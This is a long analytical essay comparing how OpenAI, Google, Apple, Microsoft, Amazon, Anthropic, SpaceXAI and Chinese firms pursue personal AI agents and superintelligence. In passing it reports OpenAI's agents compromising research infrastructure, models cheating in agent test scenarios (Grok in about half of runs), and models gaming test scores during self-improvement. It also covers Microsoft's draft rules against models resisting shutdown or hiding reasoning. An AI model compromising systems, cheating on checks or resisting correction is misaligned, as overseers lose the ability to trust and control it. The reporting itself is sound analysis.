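OpenAI's main advantage over Meta's agent, Muse, is its audience. In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and about 50 million paying subscribers. That user count, now ten months old, includes people who only ask an occasional question, so it is not comparable with the 10 million who have set up Muse. But OpenAI can offer each new agent feature to these weekly users, just as Meta can offer Muse through WhatsApp.

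### The device

OpenAI is also building hardware with Jony Ive, who led design at Apple when it made the iPhone. It agreed to buy Ive's startup, io, for $6.5 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker*, 2026). The first product will reportedly be a speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own (Constantin, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, 2026). According to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), OpenAI designed the speaker to learn about its users and their surroundings, and is also developing a lamp and considering glasses.

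OpenAI has been more careful than the press about the date of its first device. Sina's *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in January that the company was "on track" to unveil a device in the second half of 2026, but he did not promise to sell it that year. MacRumors gave early 2027 as the speaker's release date, and Kanchwala's *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker* gave 2027. In late November OpenAI was still developing the device and had about a month left to unveil it on Lehane's schedule.

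RBC's *Создатель iPod объяснил, зачем OpenAI собственное устройство* (2026) reports that Tony Fadell, who created the iPod, thinks OpenAI wants its own hardware to collect information it cannot get through a smartphone. Apple and Google control what an app on their phones can see and hear. A speaker with a camera on the kitchen counter would give ChatGPT a view of the household without Apple's or Google's permission, although the rest of the family and any visitors would need to accept it too. Meta's glasses raise the same problem with strangers in the street.

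### The March 2028 target

OpenAI announced its research targets in a livestream on October 28, 2025. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, reported two of them: an assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and a fully automated researcher by 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the second to mean a system that handles entire research projects by itself. The Information reported that Pachocki made a milder prediction on the same livestream, that systems could do "more advanced AI research" than an intern by March 2028.

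| Date | What OpenAI expects by March 2028 | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" | "Tracking toward" it |
| June 2026 | AI doing "a significant fraction of our research", alongside people | "May have" it |
| September 2026 | "An automated AI researcher" that can work under human supervision | "Making strong progress" |

OpenAI has kept the same date but changed its description of the goal. The June version is by far the weakest. If AI did a third of OpenAI's research in March 2028 and people did the rest, the company would meet the June goal but not the one Altman set in October. In September the company went back to an automated researcher, this time with a human supervisor. Supervision doesn't necessarily make the goal much easier, since doctoral students run whole projects under a professor's supervision. How much easier it gets depends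 on how often the supervisor has to step in, and OpenAI has not set a limit on that.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its intern target, defining an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet it estimates that in October, agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. These statements can both be true because the definition allows for human direction and does not specify how often the intern must succeed. OpenAI could declare the 2028 goal met on equally loose terms.

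### How OpenAI graded its agents

The 35% comes from OpenAI's follow-up report of November 18, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. OpenAI grouped tasks that its researchers had chosen to give to coding agents in the course of their work by how long a person would probably need for them. It then estimated how often the agents finished without anyone stepping in.

OpenAI said in the September report that a second AI agent graded each task by looking for evidence of how it had turned out, and that the company left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

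From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs. The gap is unsurprising because a failing training run usually shows known symptoms, such as a sudden jump in error, while serving code has to be both correct and fast across many chips.

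As The Rundown AI points out, the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise could come from researchers learning what to delegate. If agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, a researcher who delegated equal numbers of each would see a 52% success rate. Switching to three monitoring tasks for every serving task would raise that rate to about 66%, even if the agents never improved.

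Only a large shift of this kind would double the rate, however, and the models did improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found this improvement in tests of public models at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, but also found it increasingly hard to measure. Researchers may also have been giving the agents harder tasks, since OpenAI reported in September that they were delegating more high-level work than before. If so, the agents improved more than the figures suggest.

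### From 46% to full automation

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can save researchers a lot of time without replacing anyone. If a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, delegating it saves about an hour on average, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. If checking takes an hour, the average saving falls to 23 minutes. With the same hour of checking and the 25% success rate for serving code, the researcher would lose an average of 15 minutes by delegating.

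So the effort needed to check results matters nearly as much as the success rate, and it can vary. In October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. A new idea for training a model has no formal proof, so somebody has to test it with experiments, which take time and chips.

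Full automation would also require agents to complete long chains of work. If a project had ten steps, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent that got one attempt at each would finish about one project in 2,400. At 79% per step, it would finish about one in eleven. Real agents can retry, which helps a great deal, but only when they notice a failure.

The trend is steep enough to close much of this gap. Between March and October, the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) nearly tripled. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028, and about the same share of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Two data points can't support a confident forecast, and part of the rise may come from the changing mix. But the June version of the target, in which agents do a significant fraction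 of research alongside people, looks well within reach.

The October 2025 version is harder because the success rates cover only tasks that a person had already chosen and described. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that benchmarks built on task length miss much of real research, such as coordinating five projects with no clear test of success. OpenAI used Epoch AI's classification of research work to sort its agents' work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output in August. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from a new Epoch AI test and answers "No".

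OpenAI's researchers gave mixed accounts. Those the company interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That is a strong endorsement from people who use agents every day, although the choice was hypothetical.

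The amount of work that agents do is a poorer guide. By October, agents at OpenAI worked 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day, up from 3.1 in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that the 3.1 figure shows how much work the company gives to agents, and does not mean that each researcher has three replacements. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a forum comment on the November data, noted that code written per person had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If experiments are the bottleneck, more code will not speed research up by much. But better code could make each experiment more informative, which a count of experiments would miss.

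In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam calculates that at 80% success, an extrapolation of METR's measure gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally. A large gap is plausible because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score. OpenAI's figures are also strict in one respect, since a single human intervention keeps a task from counting as an unaided success, even if the agent did nearly all the work. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of project an agent can run alone, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped.

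Safety problems could delay the target as well. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability. Computing for Astra-class training experiments fell 59% the following week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving to other models. Restricting one model may therefore slow the company's research much less than it slows work on that model.

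### How OpenAI and Meta differ

OpenAI's stated aims no longer match Zuckerberg's 2025 remark about rivals automating all valuable work, though the remark was close to the definition of AGI in the company's charter. Altman and Pachocki see deciding what is worth doing as people's long-term job. Like Meta, they argue that spreading AI widely is safer than concentrating it.

The two companies disagree more about speed. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, and in November OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree limits on capability. Zuckerberg worries that even a month's delay could lose America its lead. Yet OpenAI is the one with a public deadline for automating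 AI research, the step most likely to speed up AI development. Its position is consistent only if it would stop when its safeguards fell behind. Its two-week pause in July is some evidence that it would, though such a short pause required fairly little sacrifice.

The companies also have different customers. Advertisers provide nearly all of Meta's revenue, while OpenAI built its business on subscriptions and on selling its models to companies and developers. A subscriber who distrusts ChatGPT can cancel, which gives OpenAI a direct reason to serve that person well. The difference is shrinking. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 for users of the free version and the cheapest plan, and Meta sells Muse subscriptions from $20 a month, the price at which OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in 2023.

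Free users of either product get a limited amount of AI. Altman and Pachocki go further than Zuckerberg in wanting AI to be available to everyone "to use as much as they need". That could be a lot when someone else pays, since Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up agent bills of $23,000 a day.

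## Google, Apple, Microsoft and other American firms

Meta and OpenAI have to persuade people to connect their mail, photos and calendars to a new agent. Google already stores these things for many of them, Apple makes the phones they carry, and Microsoft makes the software they work in. Amazon has speakers in people's homes, and SpaceXAI owns the social network X. Anthropic has none of these advantages, but it makes some of the best models in the world. These last six firms have different aims, and not all of them talk about superintelligence.

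### Google

In January 2026, Google launched a feature that lets Gemini, its assistant, use what Google already holds about a person. Woodward (2026), who runs the Gemini app, wrote in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that the best assistants don't only know the world, they "know you and help you navigate it". Google released the feature as a test version for paying subscribers in the United States and said that free users and other countries would follow.

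The feature is off until the user turns it on and chooses which services to connect. The options Google lists are mail, calendar and stored files, photos and videos, YouTube history, and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping. When the user asks a question, Gemini looks through the connected services for relevant details and combines them with general knowledge. It tries to show which email or photo it relied on, so the user can check.

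Woodward used Gemini while queuing to buy tyres for the family minivan. It found the tyre size and suggested an all-weather option because Google Photos contained pictures of road trips to Oklahoma. It then read the number plate from another photo and identified the exact version of the van from Gmail. None of this took unusual intelligence, and even a much cleverer chatbot could not have supplied the number plate without access to the photos.

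More data doesn't always help Gemini understand a user better. Woodward warns that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead it to conclude that someone loves golf, when they go because they love their son. Photos record where a person was but not why. Gemini may also be slow to notice a divorce, and the user still has to correct such mistakes.

Woodward presents it as an advantage that Google already has the data, so it needn't go to another company. Google says it doesn't train Gemini directly on people's inboxes or photo libraries. It does train on their questions and Gemini's answers, after filtering out or obscuring personal details. Since an answer can repeat what was in an email, private information can still end up in the training data if the filter misses it. Like Meta, Google earns most of its money from advertising, so users have the same reason to wonder whose interest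 a shopping tip serves.

Google's models are about as strong as anyone's. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third overall in November 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier another version, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place, although only selected users could try it. Neon also did about as well as Anthropic's best models at agentic coding, at roughly half the cost per task. Low cost matters a great deal to Google because it wants to offer an assistant to everyone with an Android phone.

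### Apple

Apple wants Siri to help people "find information and get things done throughout the day", in the words of its software chief, Craig Federighi. Apple (2026) announced a new version, Siri AI, on June 8. It can search a person's messages, emails and photos, use what is on the screen, and act inside apps. A user can ask for the restaurant a friend recommended or the confirmation number in an old hotel email. Most of the examples Apple gave involve finding, drafting or editing something. The example closest to spending money was splitting a bill with friends, whereas Meta's Muse shops on the open web.

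Apple promised a more personal Siri in 2024 but then had to postpone it. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple's next models would build on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple had concluded that Google offered the most capable foundation. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

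For Siri AI, Apple and Google built five new models, which iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* calls cousins of Gemini. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes Federighi saying that Apple uses no code from the Gemini app, none of the models that Google offers its customers, and no Google Search. Two of the five models run on the user's device and two on servers with Apple's chips. Apple trained these four on proprietary data and refined them with the outputs of Google's frontier models, which amounts to distillation with Google's permission. The fifth and strongest model handles complex reasoning and agentic work, and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple rates it as similar in quality to Google's frontier models.

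Suppose someone asks Siri to find Friday's hotel booking and draft a message about it to a friend. Software on the phone called the System Orchestrator finds the email by searching an index of the user's content, which is also stored on the phone. It then looks up which actions the messaging app allows. A small model on the phone can write the draft if the request is simple. Otherwise, the orchestrator sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can store or read it. Outside researchers can check this. The protection now has to work on machines in Google's data centres as well as Apple's own. Meta has promised comparable protection for Muse.

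Siri AI reached the public in September, though Apple still calls it a beta. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on October 26, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026). According to an Apple announcement quoted in Tsai's *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026), four more languages should follow by the end of the year, but Siri AI is still unavailable on iPhones, iPads and watches in the European Union. Apple also left China out at launch. There are over 2 billion Apple devices, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Taps Google Gemini to Power Siri AI*, but far fewer can use Siri AI because it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer.

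Pandey (2026), in *Why the EU won't get iOS 27's biggest new feature*, reports that Apple blames the European gap on a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open some of their features to competitors. Apple says it wants a solution that protects users' privacy and security. This is a fair concern because an assistant with access to every message could do a lot of damage. But Apple's main advantage, its control of the phone, would also be worth much less if rival assistants could reach messages and apps as easily as Siri does.

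For now, Apple decides how other assistants reach its users. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, explains that the new app opens with Siri and lets people switch to ChatGPT. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini can connect to Siri through an extension system. Most people rarely change a default, so even an assistant that is one tap away is at a greater disadvantage than it might seem.

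### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft entered the race late because its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). After those limits were lifted, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, set up a superintelligence team in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) gave the team the goal of building very advanced AI that serves people and stays "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits".

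The limits exclude much of what others mean by superintelligence. Suleyman does not want a highly autonomous system, and Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* adds that the system must not be able to improve itself. He would rather build a series of specialised systems, which he thinks would be easier to contain, than one that beats people at everything. His example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's published case challenges. He says doctors solve about 20% at best.

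Suleyman accepts that keeping people in control through such limits will mean giving up some capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). Albergotti thinks this trade-off suits Microsoft's business, because its customers would be happy with average intelligence that was superhumanly reliable. That seems right for work such as accounting, but it is less clear that Microsoft could keep its limits if a rival's less restricted model were both more capable and reliable enough.

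In September 2026 Microsoft turned the idea into rules with a draft code of conduct for its models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that under the draft a model may never resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, expand the goals it has received, or hide its reasoning. Any agent it delegates work to must accept the same limits. Neither users nor the businesses that deploy the model can override these rules. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that any breach would count as a failure, a rule meant for models that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

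The code will guide Microsoft's models only from 2027, and it is much easier to write that a model must accept shutdown than to train one that always does. Suleyman admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could control an AI that is smarter than they are and keeps improving. The ban on autonomy also looks softer in other documents. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to test whether its most advanced models can do expert work by themselves, including AI research, and to rate the danger on a four-level scale from low to critical. This suggests that Microsoft has not firmly ruled out building such a model, although the test is also useful for catching abilities that nobody intended.

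Microsoft's decision to put agents into Windows 11 is compatible with Suleyman's warning that AI improving AI is dangerous, although Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, sees a tension between them. An agent that sorts files on a laptop isn't designing its successor. Suleyman's preference for specialised systems is harder to reconcile with his promise of a "perfect and cheap AI companion" for everyone who wants one, which would adapt to their life, get things done and push back when that is in their interest. If this companion could use separate superhuman systems for medicine, law and engineering, its user would have something close to the general superintelligence that Suleyman wants to avoid. Whether this combination would be safer than a single general system depends on who controls the connections between its parts.

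Microsoft's current personal assistant is Copilot, which is built into Windows and its office software and partly relies on OpenAI's models. The company is trying to reduce that reliance. Ali Farhadi, who now leads the superintelligence team, told Foley in *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) that self-sufficiency is a long-term mission. In November Microsoft released seven models of its own. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that one of them, MAI Code 2, is meant for the coding version of Copilot.

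The most ambitious is MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced in October. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them, about 3%, for any one piece of text, which keeps the cost down. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), Suleyman told staff that it beat the model underlying GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the compute to train. That would be a large gain in efficiency, but Suleyman relied on confidential information about OpenAI's models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. GPT-5.6 was also no longer OpenAI's best model by then. And MAI-Base-2 has been through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and images, while much of what makes an agent dependable comes from later stages.

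### Amazon, Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Amazon talks more about getting chores done than about superintelligence. In February 2025 it introduced Alexa+, a personal assistant priced at about $20 a month, or free with Prime. Alexa+ can order groceries, book restaurant tables and control home lights and locks. Amazon already has its customers' purchase histories, addresses and payment details, so Alexa+ needs less new information to shop for them than a new agent would. At launch it used both Amazon's own models and Anthropic's Claude.

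Amazon also makes Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models available to the public. That puts Amazon ahead of Meta in open models. Anyone can download Ergo and build a personal agent on it without sending data to Amazon, so the model helps Amazon's reputation with developers more than it helps Alexa.

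Anthropic says its mission is to ensure that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would work on problems such as disease and poverty. This vision is closer to a national laboratory than to a personal assistant. Most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses and developers, many of whom use Claude to write software. Individuals can also subscribe and connect Claude to their email or let it work on files on their computer. But Anthropic has no phone, operating system or social network, and starts with no information about a new customer.

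Anthropic's advantage is its model, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two that Artificial Analysis placed above Gemini 4 Neon in November. Gray Swan, a security company, found in December that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs across 25 test scenarios for agents, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon cheated twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

In the same tests, Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, cheated in 50.9% of runs. The test scenarios may not resemble household errands, but cheating about half the time is alarming for software that might pay someone's bills. Elon Musk founded SpaceXAI in 2023 as xAI, to "understand the true nature of the universe", and merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Grok answers questions inside X, where it can use what people are currently posting, and offers animated companions for conversation. It also runs in cars from Tesla,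 a separate company that Musk leads. Public posts are useful for following the news, but they contain much less of a person's life than an inbox does.

### How the firms compare

The table adds Meta and OpenAI to the six. The rankings date from late October to early December 2026. The user figures come from the companies or the press and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

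| Firm | Model strength | Personal data | Device or operating system | Existing users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon: third | Mail, files, photos, searches, maps, videos watched | Android | 750 million a month for Gemini (early 2026) |
| Apple | Built with Google; near Gemini's level, according to Apple | Messages, mail, photos, screen contents | iPhone, iPad, Mac, Watch | Over 2 billion devices, many too old for Siri AI |
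| Microsoft | MAI-Base-2: only Microsoft's own comparison | Work email, documents, calendars | Windows | About 1 billion on Windows 11 (January 2026) |
| Amazon | Ergo: about six months behind | Purchases, addresses, viewing, smart homes | Echo speakers, Fire TV | 600 million Alexa devices (2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2: top two | Only what users connect | None | Mainly businesses and developers |
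| SpaceXAI | Grok: outside the top three | Activity on X | None of its own | Over 600 million on X (2025) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: top two | Past chats and connected services | None yet | Over 900 million a week (February 2026) |
| Meta | Muse Wonder: 14 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 | Social media activity; for Muse, what users connect | Glasses | 3.64 billion a day |

Google is the only firm strong in all four columns. That position also brings close scrutiny from regulators, and a serious privacy failure could damage its mail and search businesses as well as Gemini. Microsoft looks nearly as well placed, but more for offices than for homes. Many people's Windows computers belong to their employers, and few people would want a work assistant to know about private matters such as a divorce.

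A company that holds personal data may also need permission to use it. Google needs a user's consent before Gemini reads their mail. A small firm whose users connect everything could know them better than a large firm knows users who decline.

### Whether access matters more than the best model

Apple shows how far a company can get on its access to users alone. After falling years behind in AI, it turned to Google, a competitor, for one of the best models in the world, at a reported $1 billion a year. Court documents from the US antitrust case against Google show that Google paid Apple about twenty times as much in 2022, roughly $20 billion, to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, including on the iPhone.

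The comparison exaggerates the difference, because search advertising is a mature business and Google can also license its models to other customers. But competition kept the price low, since Apple could have chosen among several laboratories with models of similar quality. That competition may not last, and a laboratory that pulled clearly ahead could raise its price or refuse to sell.

Siri and Alexa were already on hundreds of millions of devices when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but people went out of their way to use ChatGPT because it was far better, even though OpenAI didn't make a phone. A company with a large enough lead in models can therefore win users even when a rival controls the device. A small lead probably isn't enough, since few people would change assistants for a slightly better model.

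Anthropic has hardly any of Apple's advantages, but it already takes in many billions of dollars a year, because companies that want software written care mostly about whether it works. Businesses can also connect Claude to their own records, so Anthropic doesn't need to have collected the data beforehand. Claude reaches consumers partly through other firms' products, such as Alexa+ and the Siri extensions. Those firms control what Claude can see there and could replace it.

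For a personal agent, access to users probably matters more than model quality for now, since everyday errands don't need the best model and Apple has shown that a company can buy one nearly as good. For superintelligence, the model matters far more, because access to a user's old emails won't make a system better at physics than the best experts. Anthropic could build superintelligence first and still have no direct way to reach most people. If another company agreed to sell it the technology, Apple could supply personal superintelligence to a billion people without having built it.

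### Whether these firms are in the race at all

Of these firms, only Meta has declared "personal superintelligence" its goal. Most of the others are arguably engaged in ordinary product competition rather than a race to build it. Apple is the clearest example. It calls Siri AI an assistant, does not promise superintelligence and relies on Google for much of the frontier research. Amazon has similar plans for Alexa. Both companies are competing to provide personal agents, and their products do not require an AI that outperforms experts.

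The "country of geniuses" described by Anthropic's Dario Amodei would be a superintelligence by most definitions, but its main users would be laboratories and companies rather than individuals. SpaceXAI's aim of understanding the universe also has little to do with helping people manage their daily lives, though Grok's companions are personal in another sense.

Suleyman wrote that Microsoft did not accept "narratives about a race to AGI", and a set of specialised systems would not meet any definition of superintelligence that requires breadth. Still, Microsoft named its team after superintelligence, promises a companion for everyone and compares its models with OpenAI's in front of its staff. Suleyman also worries that less safe versions of superintelligence could develop faster, which suggests that Microsoft does face competition.

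The objection is weakest against Google. Google avoids Meta's phrase, but it sells an assistant personalized to its user, and Hassabis has described a universal assistant as a goal for Gemini. DeepMind is also trying to build AGI and studies what would come after it. If Google succeeded at both, it would have built what Zuckerberg described.

Firms can also speed up the race without sharing its goal. A company that only wants a better voice assistant may help pay for another company's work on superintelligence. Apple's payments help fund Gemini, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and uses Claude in Alexa+.

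## China's firms and government

Several Chinese companies are building personal agents, and some already run the services an agent would use. Alibaba has shops and a travel agency, Tencent has the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance has Doubao, the country's leading chatbot. Three smaller firms, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, publish some of the strongest open-weight models. All six have much less access to advanced chips than their American rivals.

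### Alibaba's path to superintelligence

On September 24, 2025, eight weeks after Zuckerberg's letter, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI was now certain and only a beginning. He said the final goal was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people in every respect. According to *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted that goal before.

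Wu described three stages of AI development. In the first, which he called the emergence of intelligence, AI acquires general intelligence by learning from human knowledge. In the second, which he called autonomous action, it masters tools and programming and uses them to help people. *Ali Wu Yongming* (2025), a news summary of the speech, reports that he thought the industry had reached this second stage. The last stage is AI that improves itself, or "self-iterating systems" (TechNode, 2025).

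According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu expected AGI to free people from 80% of routine work and superintelligence to supply "super scientists" and "super engineers". That vision is closer to Amodei's country of geniuses than to an assistant that knows its user. Alibaba would sell the intelligence through its cloud business, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict huge demand for computing.

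Wu gives no dates for the stages and no tests for when one ends, and he has already changed their labels. TMTPost's *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (2025) reports that in November he named AGI as the second stage and described it as already a reality. Six weeks earlier, he had placed general intelligence in the first stage.

At the next conference, in September 2026, Alibaba (2026) announced that it was training Qwen 4 and that later versions would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. It also reported progress on recursive self-improvement. In a month of fully automated runs, its Qwen3.8-Max model went through 33 cycles of designing training pipelines, checking data, running experiments and diagnosing errors. The model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45.

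Qwen3.8-Max changed its own training, which goes well beyond revising a draft answer. But it was refining an existing model, while the self-improvement in Wu's last stage would have to produce better successors repeatedly. The five-point gain is also hard to judge without knowing how much Alibaba's engineers could have achieved in the same month. When automated training uses test scores as feedback, a model can get better at the tests without getting much better at anything else.

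Wu said at the same event that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people and might eventually do 1,000 times as much as people, an increase of more than 33,000-fold. This forecast is about the quantity of machine thinking, which could grow greatly through routine tasks such as booking restaurants without any of it being superintelligent.

### An assistant with its own shops

Alibaba launched its Qwen app in November 2025. Two months later, it connected the app to its shopping site Taobao, its travel agency Fliggy, its map service, and Alipay, the payment service of its affiliate Ant Group. Alibaba said the app had more than 100 million monthly users by then.

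If someone asks Qwen to order bubble tea for four people, the app finds a nearby shop, fills the basket and shows the order in the chat. The user then confirms it and pays through Alipay without opening another app. Muse usually has to work through a shop's website, so Qwen's direct connections should break less often and give strangers fewer chances to plant hidden instructions.

Alibaba earns money from merchants on Taobao, so it has a reason to keep Qwen's users on its own services even when a product is cheaper on a rival site such as JD.com. Qwen's early sales figures are hard to interpret. In February 2026, Alibaba reported 120 million orders through Qwen in six days, far more than Muse could plausibly have handled in its first weeks, but Alibaba was spending 3 billion yuan on a holiday promotion that included free drinks.

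The app has since become more of an agent. In August it gained scheduled tasks, an office assistant and a marketplace for agents, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026). Alibaba also let other companies build agents that run inside the app. China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026) describes a courier's agent that remembers the user's address and arranges a delivery from a one-sentence request, and a fund company's agent that suggests investments based on the user's portfolio. The fund company's agent could favor the company's own funds.

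In October Alibaba was preparing a separate assistant, Qwen Go, which would claim compensation for delayed flights and pursue refunds for purchases, according to TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026). Refunds would test the assistant's loyalty to its user better than shopping would, because helping someone buy things also benefits Alibaba, while getting a refund from a Taobao merchant takes money from one of Alibaba's own customers.

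Alibaba does not make phones, so it is offering its agent to companies that do. *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026) describes a complete set of agent software for manufacturers. Honor was the first to adopt it, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter*.

### ByteDance, Tencent and the barriers between apps

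ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also makes the chatbot Doubao. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts Doubao at 345 million monthly users in September 2026. ChatGPT has more users worldwide, but it does not officially operate in China.

In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE sold a small batch of phones with a preview of a Doubao assistant that could operate other companies' apps. The assistant had unusually deep access to the phone's operating system. It looked at the screen, worked out where a person would tap, and sent the tap itself. Someone looking for the lowest price on a pair of shoes could have it search several shopping apps and compare the results, without the cooperation of those apps' makers.

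The apps' makers objected within days. WeChat logged some users out, and Alipay and Taobao also put up obstacles. ByteDance then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps, some games and schemes that reward people for using an app.

The rival companies had a good security argument for blocking the agent, because software that reads a banking app and presses its buttons behaves much like software used by thieves. They also had a commercial motive, since shopping apps earn money when people browse and look at adverts, and an agent does neither. A company with both motives can always mention only security, so it would help to have a neutral body decide which blocks are necessary.

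Tencent could avoid this problem inside WeChat, which has more than 1.4 billion monthly users. People use it to chat, pay and open mini-programs, which are small apps that other businesses run inside WeChat. An agent there could book a doctor or call a taxi through mini-programs built for those tasks, without reading screenshots. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2025 that WeChat would eventually have such an agent. Tencent has since let people link the open-source agent OpenClaw to WeChat. Tencent's caution makes sense, because a mistake in WeChat could affect most of the country at once.

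Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance cannot yet offer an agent that handles everything, because each holds only part of a person's data. A typical person in China has messages with Tencent, purchases with Alibaba and its competitors, and a viewing history with ByteDance. In the United States, Google holds much more of this data itself. Better models will not remove the barriers between the Chinese companies, but phone makers might, because they control the operating system and do not sell the goods and services an agent would order.

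### Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek

Moonshot, a Beijing startup, makes the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot began selling access on October 23 and released the weights on November 4. The price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

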